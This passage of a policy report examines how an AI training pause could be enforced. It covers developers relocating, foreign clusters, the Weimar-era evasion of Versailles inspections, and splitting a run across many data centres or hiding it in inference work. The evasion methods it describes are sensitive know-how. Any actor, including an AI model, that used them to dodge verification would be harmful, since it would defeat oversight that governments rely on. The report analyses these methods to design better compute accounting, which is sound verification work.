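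A developer might try to escape a pause by moving its headquarters to another country. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its base to Singapore in 2025. A rule based only on the current headquarters would treat such a company as Singaporean even if most of its engineers and owners were Chinese. A pause should therefore continue to bind any company it covered at the start, wherever the company later moves.

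Governments can also regulate their citizens abroad. In October 2022 the United States required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to obtain a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers there. A pause law could similarly forbid a country's citizens to work on a prohibited training run anywhere. Few people can manage such a run, and many of them would want to go home afterwards, so the threat of punishment there would help deter them. The law would have little effect on engineers from countries that had not joined the pause.

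### Three foreign clusters

The table applies these forms of pressure to three hypothetical cases. In all three, the United States has imposed a pause on its own developers. In the second and third rows, it also wants to stop a foreign developer.

| Cluster | Control through chips | Control through the developer | Who can let inspectors in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer in the Gulf | Strong before delivery | Strong | Host government, perhaps as a licence condition |
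| Chinese developer in Malaysia | Moderate | Almost none for Washington, strong for Beijing | Malaysia |
| Foreign developer using non-US chips in a non-participating state | Weak for Washington, possibly strong for the supplier's government | Depends on the developer's home state | Host government |

In May 2025 OpenAI and partners including the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. Using the earlier power figures, 200 megawatts could run about 140,000 H100s, enough to complete the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP example run in about a week. The new remote-access control would not apply to such a run, because OpenAI is headquartered in California. But the rule restored chip licensing for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates, according to Morrison Foerster, so the US government can attach conditions to the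 hardware. It can also order OpenAI to stop the run and demand its logs.

A cluster in the Gulf is thus well within the reach of a government that wants to enforce a pause. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than law, since the same government has promoted chip sales to the region. If OpenAI's partner owned the chips and had a copy of the weights, it could also carry on training after OpenAI withdrew, and an American court would have much less power over the partner. A week is too short for a diplomatic protest, so the right to inspect and shut down a run has to be in the licence before the chips leave.

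Suppose a Chinese developer used a cluster in Malaysia like the one in Jakarta. At 5,800 H100-equivalents, the cluster would be more than seven times the remote-access threshold, so the operator would need a licence. If the operator ignored the rule, BIS could cut off its future supply. A company that hopes to expand would probably drop the customer, but an operator created for a single contract has less to lose. Malaysia could enter the site under its own law, and it has shown some willingness to control American chips. Since July 2025 it has required permits for exporting them or shipping them onward, but these permits do not restrict what a customer does with chips that stay in the country. China could order the developer to stop, which is one reason a pause would be much easier to enforce in Malaysia if it included China.

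The US government would lose most of its power over the hardware if a company bought chips from a non-American supplier. The most likely alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips might itself violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A company that buys nothing from American suppliers and has no business in the United States could ignore that warning.

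A government may be less free to do so. That same month, Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office retracted the remarks a day later without giving a reason. Whether or not it explains the retraction, a host state that trades heavily with the United States has to consider that relationship when it chooses chips. If a host with fewer such ties used Huawei's chips, Beijing would have the control over them that Washington has over Nvidia's, and could attach the same conditions to their export. If neither China nor the developer's home government joined the pause, a verifier could know everything about the cluster and still have nobody to report it to who could close it.

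## How Weimar Germany evaded arms limits in the Soviet Union

In the 1920s the German army tested tanks, military aircraft and poison gas at bases in the Soviet Union, because the Treaty of Versailles banned this work in Germany. The Soviet government had not signed the treaty, and Allied inspectors had no right to enter the country. British and French officials knew the outlines of the arrangement by the end of 1926 and did almost nothing about it.

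### What the treaty banned and what inspectors could see

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and denied Germany an air force, tanks, submarines and poison gas. The Allies sent three commissions, for the army, the navy and aviation, to check that Germany complied. According to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, the inspectors could demand documents, visit factories and depots, collect weapons and watch their destruction. If they found a violation, they could only report it to the Allied governments, which then had to decide whether to act.

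The largest inspection body, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. By 1924 the inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories. Their work stopped after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations in January 1923, and resumed in September 1924 with about 800 visits in six weeks. Many sites had advance warning of inspections, according to *Long-Term Deception* (Brian Gordon, 2018), an article on German air rearmament that builds on the historian Barton Whaley's work. The inspectors also lost time on rumours, such as one about prams that could be reassembled into machine guns.

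A smaller committee replaced the aviation commission in May 1922, and the naval commission left in September 1924. The Military Control Commission left on 31 January 1927. The League of Nations was supposed to take over but never carried out an inspection. None of these bodies could ever inspect a site outside Germany.

### What the Soviet Union gained

Germany and Soviet Russia had a common enemy in Poland, which had defeated the Red Army in 1920 and held land that had been German or Russian before the First World War. They also had things to trade, as the historian Ian Johnson explains in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024). Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted a place where German specialists could keep working on banned weapons. Leon Trotsky, who headed the Red Army, needed money, engineers and technology to rebuild an arms industry that the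 Russian civil war had wrecked.

Lenin's government leased factories to foreign companies in return for a share of the profits. Over twelve years the Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 leases and technical agreements with German firms. A total of 156 senior Soviet officers attended manoeuvres and courses in Germany from 1924 onwards. Soviet tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, which Johnson attributes partly to German help.

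Soviet officers trained beside the Germans and could examine whatever the Germans tested. When that did not satisfy them, they stole blueprints, according to Johnson's earlier War on the Rocks article, *Sowing the Wind*. The Soviet Union therefore had its own reasons to keep the programme going. Its leaders also wanted the programme kept secret so that foreign communists would not learn that the Soviet Union was working with officers who had crushed revolutionaries in Germany.

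### Lipetsk, Kama and Tomka

The two armies ran three main sites, which closed in 1933.

| Site | Dates | People | What they tested or flew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk, flying school | Leased in 1925 | About 120 German fighter pilots and nearly 100 observers | Fokker D.XIII fighters, then prototypes from six German aircraft makers |
| Kama, tank school | Construction from 1927, full operation from 1929 | More than 200 German and Soviet students | Tank prototypes from Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall |
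| Tomka, gas-testing site | Contract in 1926, with the first tests at Podosinki | German chemists and Soviet colleagues | Ways of spreading gas, especially from aircraft, and treatments for casualties |

Accounts of Lipetsk, an airfield south-east of Moscow, give different start dates because they count from different steps. Gordon traces it to secret military agreements in 1922. The Soviet air force invited German pilots there in 1924, and the German army leased the base a year later. Personnel figures also differ because they cover different groups. Those in the table, which Burns and Urquidi took largely from the historian Francis Carsten, cover trained aircrew, whereas Johnson's total of nearly 1,000 Germans includes mechanics and engineers.

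Officers formally left the army while they trained at Lipetsk, and the army's own records contained evidence of this. In 1932 the defence ministry classified its officer lists for the first time. According to Gordon, the lists would have shown that Germany had more officers than the treaty allowed and enough trained pilots for a growing air force.

The Kama tank school was near Kazan, east of Moscow. Johnson says it opened in 1927, but according to the history website Brewminate, construction began that year and the school became fully operational in 1929, when German tank prototypes arrived. Soviet designers adopted a German suspension, welded hulls and gun sights, while the Germans copied the three-man turret of the Soviet T-28 tank, which let a crew fire faster.

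The gas tests began at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow. Because some of the spraying was inaccurate and the site was so close to the capital, the two armies built a new one, Tomka, in the Saratov region on the Volga. (Johnson's earlier article places Tomka near Samara, where a separate gas factory stood.) The experiments persuaded German commanders that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning. That finding was useful to them, and it left no weapon for an inspector to find.

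### Aircraft, gas and submarine companies

Before the bases opened, Seeckt had hoped to move arms production to the Soviet Union. The aircraft maker Junkers signed a preliminary contract with the German army in March 1922 and took over a factory at Fili, outside Moscow. Fili became one of the most productive aircraft plants in the country but cost Junkers a great deal of money.

The army channelled money into such ventures through GEFU, a front company with offices in Berlin and Moscow. An outsider could not tell who was funding it from its registered name, which meant "Company for the Promotion of Commercial Enterprises", and the same is true of a front company that rents computing power today. GEFU paid for the gas factory near Samara, which, according to Burns and Urquidi, closed in 1925 after the Russians complained that the Germans were withholding information.

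The navy preserved its submarine expertise in the Netherlands. In 1922 Krupp used navy money to set up a Dutch design office, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), and staffed it with submarine designers from Kiel. Burns and Urquidi place the office in The Hague in one chapter, citing Carsten, and in Rotterdam in another. Historians usually place it in The Hague. Germany later modeled its first 24 new submarines on 250-ton boats built in Finland from Dutch-made drawings, and two others on a 750-ton boat built in Spain.

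Burns and Urquidi suggest that such work abroad was a legal way around the treaty, even though the German armed forces subsidized it. The treaty limited what Germany could do, and IvS was a private Dutch company. A pause that names only the parent company would leave a similar gap.

Historians disagree about how much German ministers knew. Seeckt wrote in 1922 that the government should have no official knowledge of the talks with Moscow, and Johnson's earlier article describes the government as largely ignorant. Drawing on the historian Hans Gatzke, Burns and Urquidi say that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least the general picture, and that some actively helped. The way the army paid for Lipetsk supports Gatzke. According to Gordon, the defence ministry and the chancellor's office overstated costs such as parts and labour in each year's budget, then diverted the surplus.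 That would have been hard to do every year without ministers noticing.

### Two exposures

Late in 1926 the owner of Junkers, angry about the losses at Fili, gave details of the programme to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On 3 December the Manchester Guardian reported that munitions were arriving in Germany from Russia under a secret plan between the two armies. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former chancellor, told the Reichstag about the Junkers factory, the gas plant and the ships that had brought artillery shells from Russia. Nationalist deputies called him a traitor, and the government lost a vote of confidence the next day.

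At the time, the Allies were deciding when to withdraw their inspectors. On 11 December, eight days after the Manchester Guardian's report, the governments announced in Geneva that the Military Control Commission would leave at the end of January. The only disputes left were over fortifications on Germany's eastern border and exports of war material. Scheidemann's speech did not change the date. In its final report, the commission wrote that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming".

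The second scandal involved the navy. Captain Walter Lohmann, head of its transport department, ran a secret fund that supported IvS and other projects. He had put some of the money into a film company, Phoebus. When Phoebus went bankrupt in August 1927, a Berlin journalist traced its finances back to the navy. The defence minister, Otto Gessler, resigned in January 1928. The cabinet then brought the secret spending under its own supervision instead of ending it.

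Work at the Soviet bases paused briefly after the scandals, then resumed and expanded with the approval of Stalin and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann. It peaked in 1931, when hundreds of people worked at the three bases and thousands more German engineers and scientists worked elsewhere in the Soviet Union. That year a German court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the magazine *Die Weltbühne*, to 18 months in prison for publishing an article about the army's secret aviation work.

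One scandal began with a contractor who had lost money and the other with a bankruptcy. Inspectors started neither, which is a good argument for letting verifiers examine payments and hear from disgruntled business partners.

### Why exposure led to so little enforcement

By 1927 British leaders saw Germany as a possible partner, while the French saw it as a future enemy, according to Johnson. France had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 with Belgian help but without British support, and the occupation had stopped inspections altogether. France was unwilling to act without Britain again.

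Many British officials also doubted that the violations mattered. In a report on the situation in January 1930, the head of the British army, General Milne, described illegal recruiting, experiments with banned weapons and arms production abroad, but concluded that the German army did not threaten the peace of Europe. Some officials thought the treaty was unfair, because the Allies had presented Germany's disarmament as the first step towards disarmament by everyone and other countries had not followed.

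Nobody was clearly responsible for responding to German violations. From 1928 Britain refused to sign protests by the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that had overseen the inspectors, because it held that the League of Nations was now in charge. Burns and Urquidi report that the conference dissolved in 1931.

After Hitler came to power in 1933, France compiled its evidence of German rearmament and sent it to London on 4 August. The British War Office agreed with about 90 percent of it, but the Foreign Office delayed its reply because it hoped to negotiate a general disarmament treaty. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, later said that the government could not offer British information as proof because it came from secret sources. On 22 January 1934 the Foreign Office instructed its ambassador to warn that taking the matter to the League of Nations would bring the two countries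 into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped it.

Burns and Urquidi conclude that the Allies failed mainly at enforcement, since they knew about most of the violations. Johnson told the Nanovic Institute, in *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, that one of his most surprising findings was how much people knew about the cooperation at the time. But Western intelligence services were better at counting soldiers and guns than at assessing technical knowledge. Johnson's *Sowing the Wind* argues that Western leaders greatly underestimated Germany's technical abilities because they did not recognise how much it had learned from its secret testing.

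These two failures needed different remedies. To detect more, the Allies would have needed access to Soviet sites, German accounts and the companies involved. To fix the failure to act, they would have needed evidence they could publish, a body with clear authority, and penalties agreed on before anyone broke the rules. More inspectors would not have helped with this second failure.

### What the Soviet bases contributed to rearmament

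The bases produced very few weapons. Burns and Urquidi, citing Carsten, report that the German army had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft in 1931. In March 1933 the army still had only enough ammunition for 14 days of war with Poland. Large-scale production began in Germany after Hitler took power. Krupp delivered its first five tanks in August 1933 and another 100 in 1934. Monthly aircraft production rose from 30 in 1933 to 425 in 1936.

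The bases contributed more in knowledge. German engineers tested several generations of designs, and instructors gained experience with equipment they could not use openly at home. In an earlier article, Johnson links the work at Kama to the Panzer I through IV, which made up most of Germany's wartime tank production up to that generation of designs, and argues that testing prototypes on a small scale let Germany keep up with other countries at a fraction of the cost.

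The Soviet bases probably saved Germany years of work, especially on tanks, which it could hardly have tested in secret at home. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, about Johnson's book, says that Hitler's six-year build-up was possible only because of the partnership, which is probably too strong. German companies also developed weapons in Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and the state airline Lufthansa gave military pilots a civilian employer. A 1926 agreement with the Allies let Germany build high-performance aircraft for races and air shows. Lipetsk produced around 120 fighter pilots, enough for a core of instructors but not for an air force.

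### How far the comparison with an AI pause holds

The Soviet Union hosted German rearmament work because it wanted investment and expertise. Under an AI pause, a state outside the agreement might protect a foreign developer's data centre for the same reasons, and to get chips. The host could also take more than the developer meant to give. Soviet officers who stole a blueprint still needed a factory to use it, but a host that copied a model's weights would have the finished product, so a developer might hesitate to train its best model there.

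The commission in Berlin would have needed Moscow's permission to enter Lipetsk, just as a regulator today needs the host country's permission to enter a foreign data centre. But the German programme left evidence at home, including inflated budgets, officers who left the army and returned, and a company losing money outside Moscow. A paused developer's payments, staff travel and data transfers could provide similar evidence.

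Weimar Germany also separated research from mass production, testing a few tanks abroad and waiting to build large numbers at home. A paused developer could likewise test new methods in small training runs overseas, then use the best ones as soon as the pause ended. A limit that covers only large runs would not prevent this, even though the methods might make the next model much cheaper to train.

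After that, the two cases differ. To turn prototypes into an army, Germany had to recruit soldiers and build thousands of weapons, which took years and was hard to hide. After Hitler ordered an expansion to 300,000 men, the army took more than 18 months to reach that size. The Allies therefore had a second chance to respond. With AI, the large training run is itself the forbidden production, and copying the result takes very little time. A file the size of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 would take less than 40 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The developer could then run the model on chips it already uses to serve customers.

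A large training run is easier to find than Lipetsk was because it needs so much computing power. The flying school needed an airfield and some biplanes, and it cost about two million of the nearly ten million marks the army budgeted for flying. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million at 2025 prices and draw about 14 megawatts, using the figures given earlier. Governments can also now watch foreign territory by satellite, which was impossible in the 1920s.

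The most serious risk may be that governments know about a violation and don't respond. The Soviet bases stayed open for more than six years after the Manchester Guardian's report. Britain and France spent five and a half months on the 1933 dossier before dropping it. The same 10,000 H100s would need two months less than that to finish the earlier example run. Governments that began to discuss penalties only after discovering such a run would probably still be talking when it finished. To respond in time, they would have to agree beforehand on what evidence is sufficient, who decides, and what happens to the developer and its host.

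Those penalties would also need lasting political support. Burns and Urquidi argue that the Allies' failure to disarm gave Germany a persuasive moral case and prepared people in Britain and America to accept its rejection of the treaty's military terms. A pause imposed on one country while its rivals kept training stronger models would invite the same complaint, and the governments asked to enforce the pause might come to agree with it.

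## One training run across several large data centres

A developer could break a pause in its own country, using data centres it has publicly announced, if verifiers assess each site separately. In multi-datacentre training, several large data centres share one training run, so no single site has to do enough of the work to cross a threshold. Because cloud companies began linking their sites for ordinary business reasons, a verifier can't treat a link between two sites as a sign of cheating.

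### Why companies link their sites

The main reason to spread a training run across several large data centres is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) reports that the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, thought some places could readily supply one gigawatt but five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry that an AI company might go bankrupt after they build power lines for it, and they could find new customers more easily for several small sites than for one enormous site.

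According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company built its second Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, far from the first in Wisconsin, because land and power were available there. A year later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips were outgrowing single data centres across the industry.

The effect of linking on the reliability of training is less clear. Nvidia promotes linking partly by saying that a developer can shift work between sites. But Epoch AI points out that every long-distance link adds a point of failure, and that linked sites need permits from several states and more complicated software.

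Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the biggest single sites they can and to link sites when they can't get enough power in one place. OpenAI's lease of a 10-gigawatt campus fits that expectation, although the lease only shows planned capacity (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

### How several sites train one model

The usual method is called data parallelism. It repeats the same cycle hundreds of thousands of times:

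1. Each site holds at least one replica, a full copy of the model. The training program divides the next batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing power.
2. Each site calculates from its share of the text how every parameter should change. These proposed changes are called gradients.
3. The chips at each site combine their gradients over the building's fast internal network. The sites then exchange the combined results over long-distance fibre.
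4. Every site applies the same overall change, so all the copies are identical again and the next batch can begin.

If the exchange is slow, the chips sit idle. The time it takes is roughly

t = (5 × 10^−6)d + 16N/B

t is in seconds, d is the distance the signal travels in kilometres, N is the number of parameters, B is the bandwidth in bits per second, and 16 is the number of bits in each parameter's gradient. A developer can reduce the second term by buying more bandwidth but can do little about the first, which depends on the speed of light in glass.

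Nvidia tested this on a model with 340 billion parameters, using 3,072 chips split equally between Oracle data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The two sites together ran at more than 96 percent of the speed of the same number of chips in one building. The signal took 21 milliseconds round trip, about twice what the formula gives, because real cables don't run straight and the equipment adds delay. Nvidia reported only the speed of training, not the quality of the resulting model.

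### Epoch AI's design for ten gigawatts

Epoch AI asked whether the same method would work for a training run about 100 times larger than Grok 4's, the largest known at the time. It designed a ring of data centres in the eastern United States, stretching from Illinois to Georgia, each near a gas power plant that is idle much of the time.

| Part of the design | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Sites | 23, with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare power each |
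| Chips | 3.7 million, in about 51,000 Nvidia GB200 racks |
| Training run | 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion work on any one token |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion |
| Network | 4,800 km of fibre carrying 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) a second |
| Cost of the network | $410 million: about $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches |
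| Cost of everything else | About $90 billion for buildings and $150 billion for servers |

Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process. The gradients of all 72 trillion parameters come to about 1.15 petabits, which the network carries in 0.19 seconds. With 0.024 seconds of delay, the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, or less than 5 percent of the processing time. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

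The network would add less than 0.2 percent to the cost of the buildings and servers, so cost is no obstacle to linking sites. The design also tolerates longer delays. The signal in Nvidia's test took twice as long as Epoch AI assumed, but even with that delay the exchange would take less than a quarter of a second.

The batch size is a weaker assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated the 1.1 billion tokens from research on much smaller runs, and DeepSeek used at most 63 million for its V3 model. If batches had to stay that small, the sites would have to exchange gradients every 0.27 seconds, and each exchange would take almost as long as the calculation before it. The run could then take up to 80 percent longer unless the developer bought more bandwidth or overlapped the exchanges with the calculations. This uncertainty applies to runs far beyond today's frontier. A run near the thresholds in current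 laws can use a much more modest network.

### Confirmed runs and announced capacity

Google has trained models across multiple sites since its first Gemini models. *Multicluster training*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, quotes Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian as saying that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites and several clusters within them. Each copy of the model ran on a group of 4,096 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and the groups exchanged gradients. Epoch AI suspects that the "sites" for Gemini 2.5 were two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps on one campus in Ohio.

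In April 2026 Google confirmed a run over a much greater distance. It had trained a 12-billion-parameter model, tiny by frontier standards, across four US regions, using a method designed for slow connections (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*).

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to *Multicluster training*. Kryś and colleagues also list GPT-4.5 as a multi-datacentre run, but say the distance between the data centres is not public. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published figures that would let an outsider work out how much of a frontier run took place at each site.

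Microsoft has described its network in more detail than the training runs that use it. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the two Fairwater sites roughly 700 miles apart. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft announced in June 2026 that the Wisconsin site was fully operational (w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026)). The company had earlier said that its long-distance AI network could carry up to 400 terabits a second. At that speed, two sites could exchange the gradients of a model the size of MAI-Base-2 in just over a tenth of a second.

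Microsoft says the Fairwater sites can train one model together, but neither of its two accounts of the network names a model trained that way. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, its earlier base model, on 8,192 chips at a single site, according to *MAI 1*, another page on Lockwood's website.

Other figures are also claims about capacity. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites, but it doesn't report a run of that size. SemiAnalysis' *Multi datacenter training*, an older report, suggested that Google could link its campuses in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train a single model. Public evidence therefore shows that frontier developers train across several data centres, but not that any has trained a frontier model across half a continent.

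### Twenty sites that each pass inspection

Suppose a pause forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer owns 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. At 40 percent of peak speed, one site performs this many FLOP in 100 days:

5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

That is about a sixth of the threshold. Even an inspector who assumed the chips ran at full theoretical speed the whole time would get 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP and have to pass the site. Inspectors at the other 19 sites would have to do the same. If all 20 sites worked on one model, they would perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the threshold.

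Every inspector in this example is right about their own building. Better instruments at each site would not help, because the rule applies to the whole training run and the inspectors measured only individual buildings.

As with front companies, a lower threshold only raises the number of data centres needed. To stay below the EU's 10^25 FLOP at each site, the developer would have to spread the same run over at least 35. Linking the largest data centres would not hide the run, because any sensible verifier would already be watching them. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta has the computing power of 769,000 H100s, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in under four days at the same rate. Site-by-site checks fail for medium-sized data centres, and a large cloud company may own dozens of these.

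### Counting by run and by owner

The remedy is to add up the computing across all of a developer's declared sites, in two different ways.

Counting by run adds up all the FLOP that went into one model, wherever the chips were. If the developer's logs are accurate, the result is the total that the pause limits. But a dishonest developer could record the work at its 20 sites as 20 unrelated jobs.

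Counting chip-hours by owner catches a training run split across several data centres. The verifier adds up all the hours the developer's chips could have run, subtracts the hours it has confirmed as permitted work, and checks whether enough remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. They suggest confirming some of the declared work by rerunning parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust, though no such data centre exists yet.

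At 40 percent of peak speed, an H100 takes about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. Each site in the example has only 12 million chip-hours in 100 days, so a site checked on its own passes without showing any records. The 20 sites together have 240 million, so the developer must account for at least 171 million of them, or 71 percent. The table gives the share for other thresholds, and for a developer that also has sole use of a site like Fairwater Atlanta.

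| Threshold | Chip-hours needed | 20 sites, 100,000 H100s in total | The same plus a 769,000-H100 site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 71 percent | 96.7 percent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 97.1 percent | 99.7 percent |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | 99.7 percent | 99.97 percent |

The required accuracy rises quickly as the threshold falls or the developer grows. At the bottom right of the table, an error of a few hours in every 10,000 could conceal a forbidden run. A developer that trained at 8-bit precision would need only half as many chip-hours, so the records would have to be even more accurate. A verifier can use a company's total to judge how much it has to explain, but a large total is not by itself evidence of a violation, because a big company may do hundreds of small, permitted runs.

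Owner-level counting also requires a complete list of sites, including rented ones and those of affiliates. If the developer in the example left six of its 20 sites off the list, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days using those six alone, even if its records for the other 14 were perfect.

The verifier also needs chip and power totals that it can compare. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. By the earlier power figures, a site with 5,000 H100s should draw around 7 megawatts. If its meter regularly shows 10 megawatts, the site may have some 2,000 undeclared chips or just inefficient cooling, and an inspector would have to check which.

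The verifier can use records of links between sites to identify which data centres could train a model together. In the example, the developer might train a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 48 trillion tokens. With batches the size of DeepSeek's and a ring as long as Epoch AI's, the sites would need about 35 terabits a second between them to keep the delay below 5 percent. A single pair of optical fibres can carry that much, whereas Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design needs about 120 pairs.

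A verifier can't rely on spotting construction work, because data centres can be linked with existing cables. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States has vast amounts of unused fibre in the ground, and Microsoft assembled part of its AI network from cables it had acquired years earlier. The records have to cover leases and how much data passes between sites, as well as new cables. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips already counts linked data centres together, so there is a legal model for treating them as one system.

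### A site with several tenants

Fairwater Atlanta shows how hard it can be to decide which company a data centre's computing should count against. Epoch AI's directory lists QTS as the builder, Microsoft as the owner of the chips, and OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users. Suppose OpenAI were under a pause and Microsoft were not. A verifier that counted the whole site against OpenAI would accuse it of training that Microsoft was free to do, while one that counted the site only against Microsoft would miss OpenAI's work there.

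The verifier needs to record who owns and who uses the chips for every chip-hour, and each hour should appear once in the accounts by owner and once in the accounts by user. Counting by owner alone would also misattribute OpenAI's planned use of a New Mexico site to Oracle, which owns the chips there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

Small errors matter at this scale because one percent of Fairwater Atlanta is equivalent to about 7,700 H100s, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 38 days. A power meter for the building could not show whether that one percent was working for OpenAI or Microsoft, but the bills or the program that assigns jobs to chips could. An auditor should compare the operator's records with the tenant's, because an operator that owns shares in its tenant, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, may not be neutral.

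A single visit would not be enough either. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company designed the Fairwater network to move different kinds of AI work around to keep the chips busy, so a tenant's share of the chips during an inspection may differ from its share that night.

### A site that serves users and also trains

A developer could declare a site as an inference centre, answer customers' questions there during the day, and use it as part of a larger training run whenever demand falls. Power readings might not reveal the training. Training normally makes a data centre's power use swing up and down as thousands of chips calculate and pause together, and those swings can destabilise the grid. Microsoft smooths them by adding work when activity drops, limiting the chips' power and storing energy on site. This helps protect the grid, but it also makes training harder for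 an outsider to detect from power readings.

Data traffic is a better clue if the site exchanges gradients in the conventional way. If each of its 5,000 H100s produced 1,000 tokens of answers a second, at 32 bits per token, the answers would total 160 megabits a second. The gradients in the 20-site example would average about 1.7 terabits a second, more than 10,000 times as much.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by physically limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. If the site's connection carried only those 160 megabits a second, its answers would still get through, but a single exchange of gradients would take 33 hours. Training methods that exchange less data weaken this check, so the limit would have to be strict.

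The check fails if the site contributes to reinforcement learning instead. In that phase, a serving site can generate millions of attempts at a task and send only the text to the site that updates the model. Generating those attempts is inference, so the site's work looks like inference from outside. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to keep track of who is training frontier models, but warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

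To cover this case, the rule itself has to count the computing that produces training examples as part of the run. Auditors could then compare the tokens a site generated with the tokens outside customers paid for. If the site produced twice as many as it sold, the developer would have to show where the rest went. Free services would complicate the comparison because they have no invoices, though they do have user logs.

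### Why better accounts would close most of this gap

The large sites in these examples are publicly known. Cloud companies announce them to investors, apply for building permits and negotiate with utilities for years. Anyone can look up the estimated power and chip count of Fairwater Atlanta in a directory that draws on satellite images. Verifiers may still miss a forbidden training run spread across such sites because nobody has the duty or legal power to add the figures together.

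The developer's own training software must track which sites are taking part and which version of the model each one holds. Otherwise the copies would drift apart and the run could not restart after a failure. Embedded evaluators with access to that software would see a run across 20 sites as a single job. A government could give outside auditors the same access by requiring developers to keep one record of each run, covering all its sites, and to share it with the auditors.

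Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state to respond to such a regime by spreading a run over undeclared sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each. They would therefore track the chips themselves from the factory onwards instead of relying on a list of buildings. Aggregation can cover only the listed sites, but it would force a cheating developer to give up the large, well-connected data centres it already has.

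## How training works over slow connections

The 20 linked sites in the earlier example needed about 35 terabits a second between them. An ordinary internet connection might carry 100 megabits a second, or 1/350,000 of that. Low-communication training closes most of that gap by having separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely, in compressed form, or both. During a pause, a developer could use it to train one model across small sites that have no special fibre between them.

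### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data-parallel training, the replicas average their gradients after every batch. With M replicas, one step is roughly

θ ← θ − γ × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M)/M

Here θ is the set of all the model's parameters, g₁ is the first replica's gradient, and γ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. The replicas therefore have to exchange a number for every parameter at every step.

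In an example from Kryś and colleagues, chips process a batch in 4 seconds and then need 60 seconds to exchange gradients over the internet, so they spend only 6.25 percent of their time computing. The delay is much worse for large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train this way at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed.

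The obvious remedy for a slow connection is to exchange updates less often. Researchers first did this in federated averaging, a method for training on many people's devices without collecting their data. Each device trains for a few steps on its own data, and then a server averages the results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo, today's leading low-communication method, back to federated averaging.

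### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", adapts federated averaging to language models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle that works as follows:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters and has its own portion of the training data.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser, the program that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. H is often between 30 and 500.
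3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its accumulated change.
4. The replicas exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average as a gradient and updates the shared model. Every replica copies the result, and the cycle starts again.

In symbols, if θ is the shared model and θ_m is replica m's version after H steps:

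Δ_m = θ − θ_m

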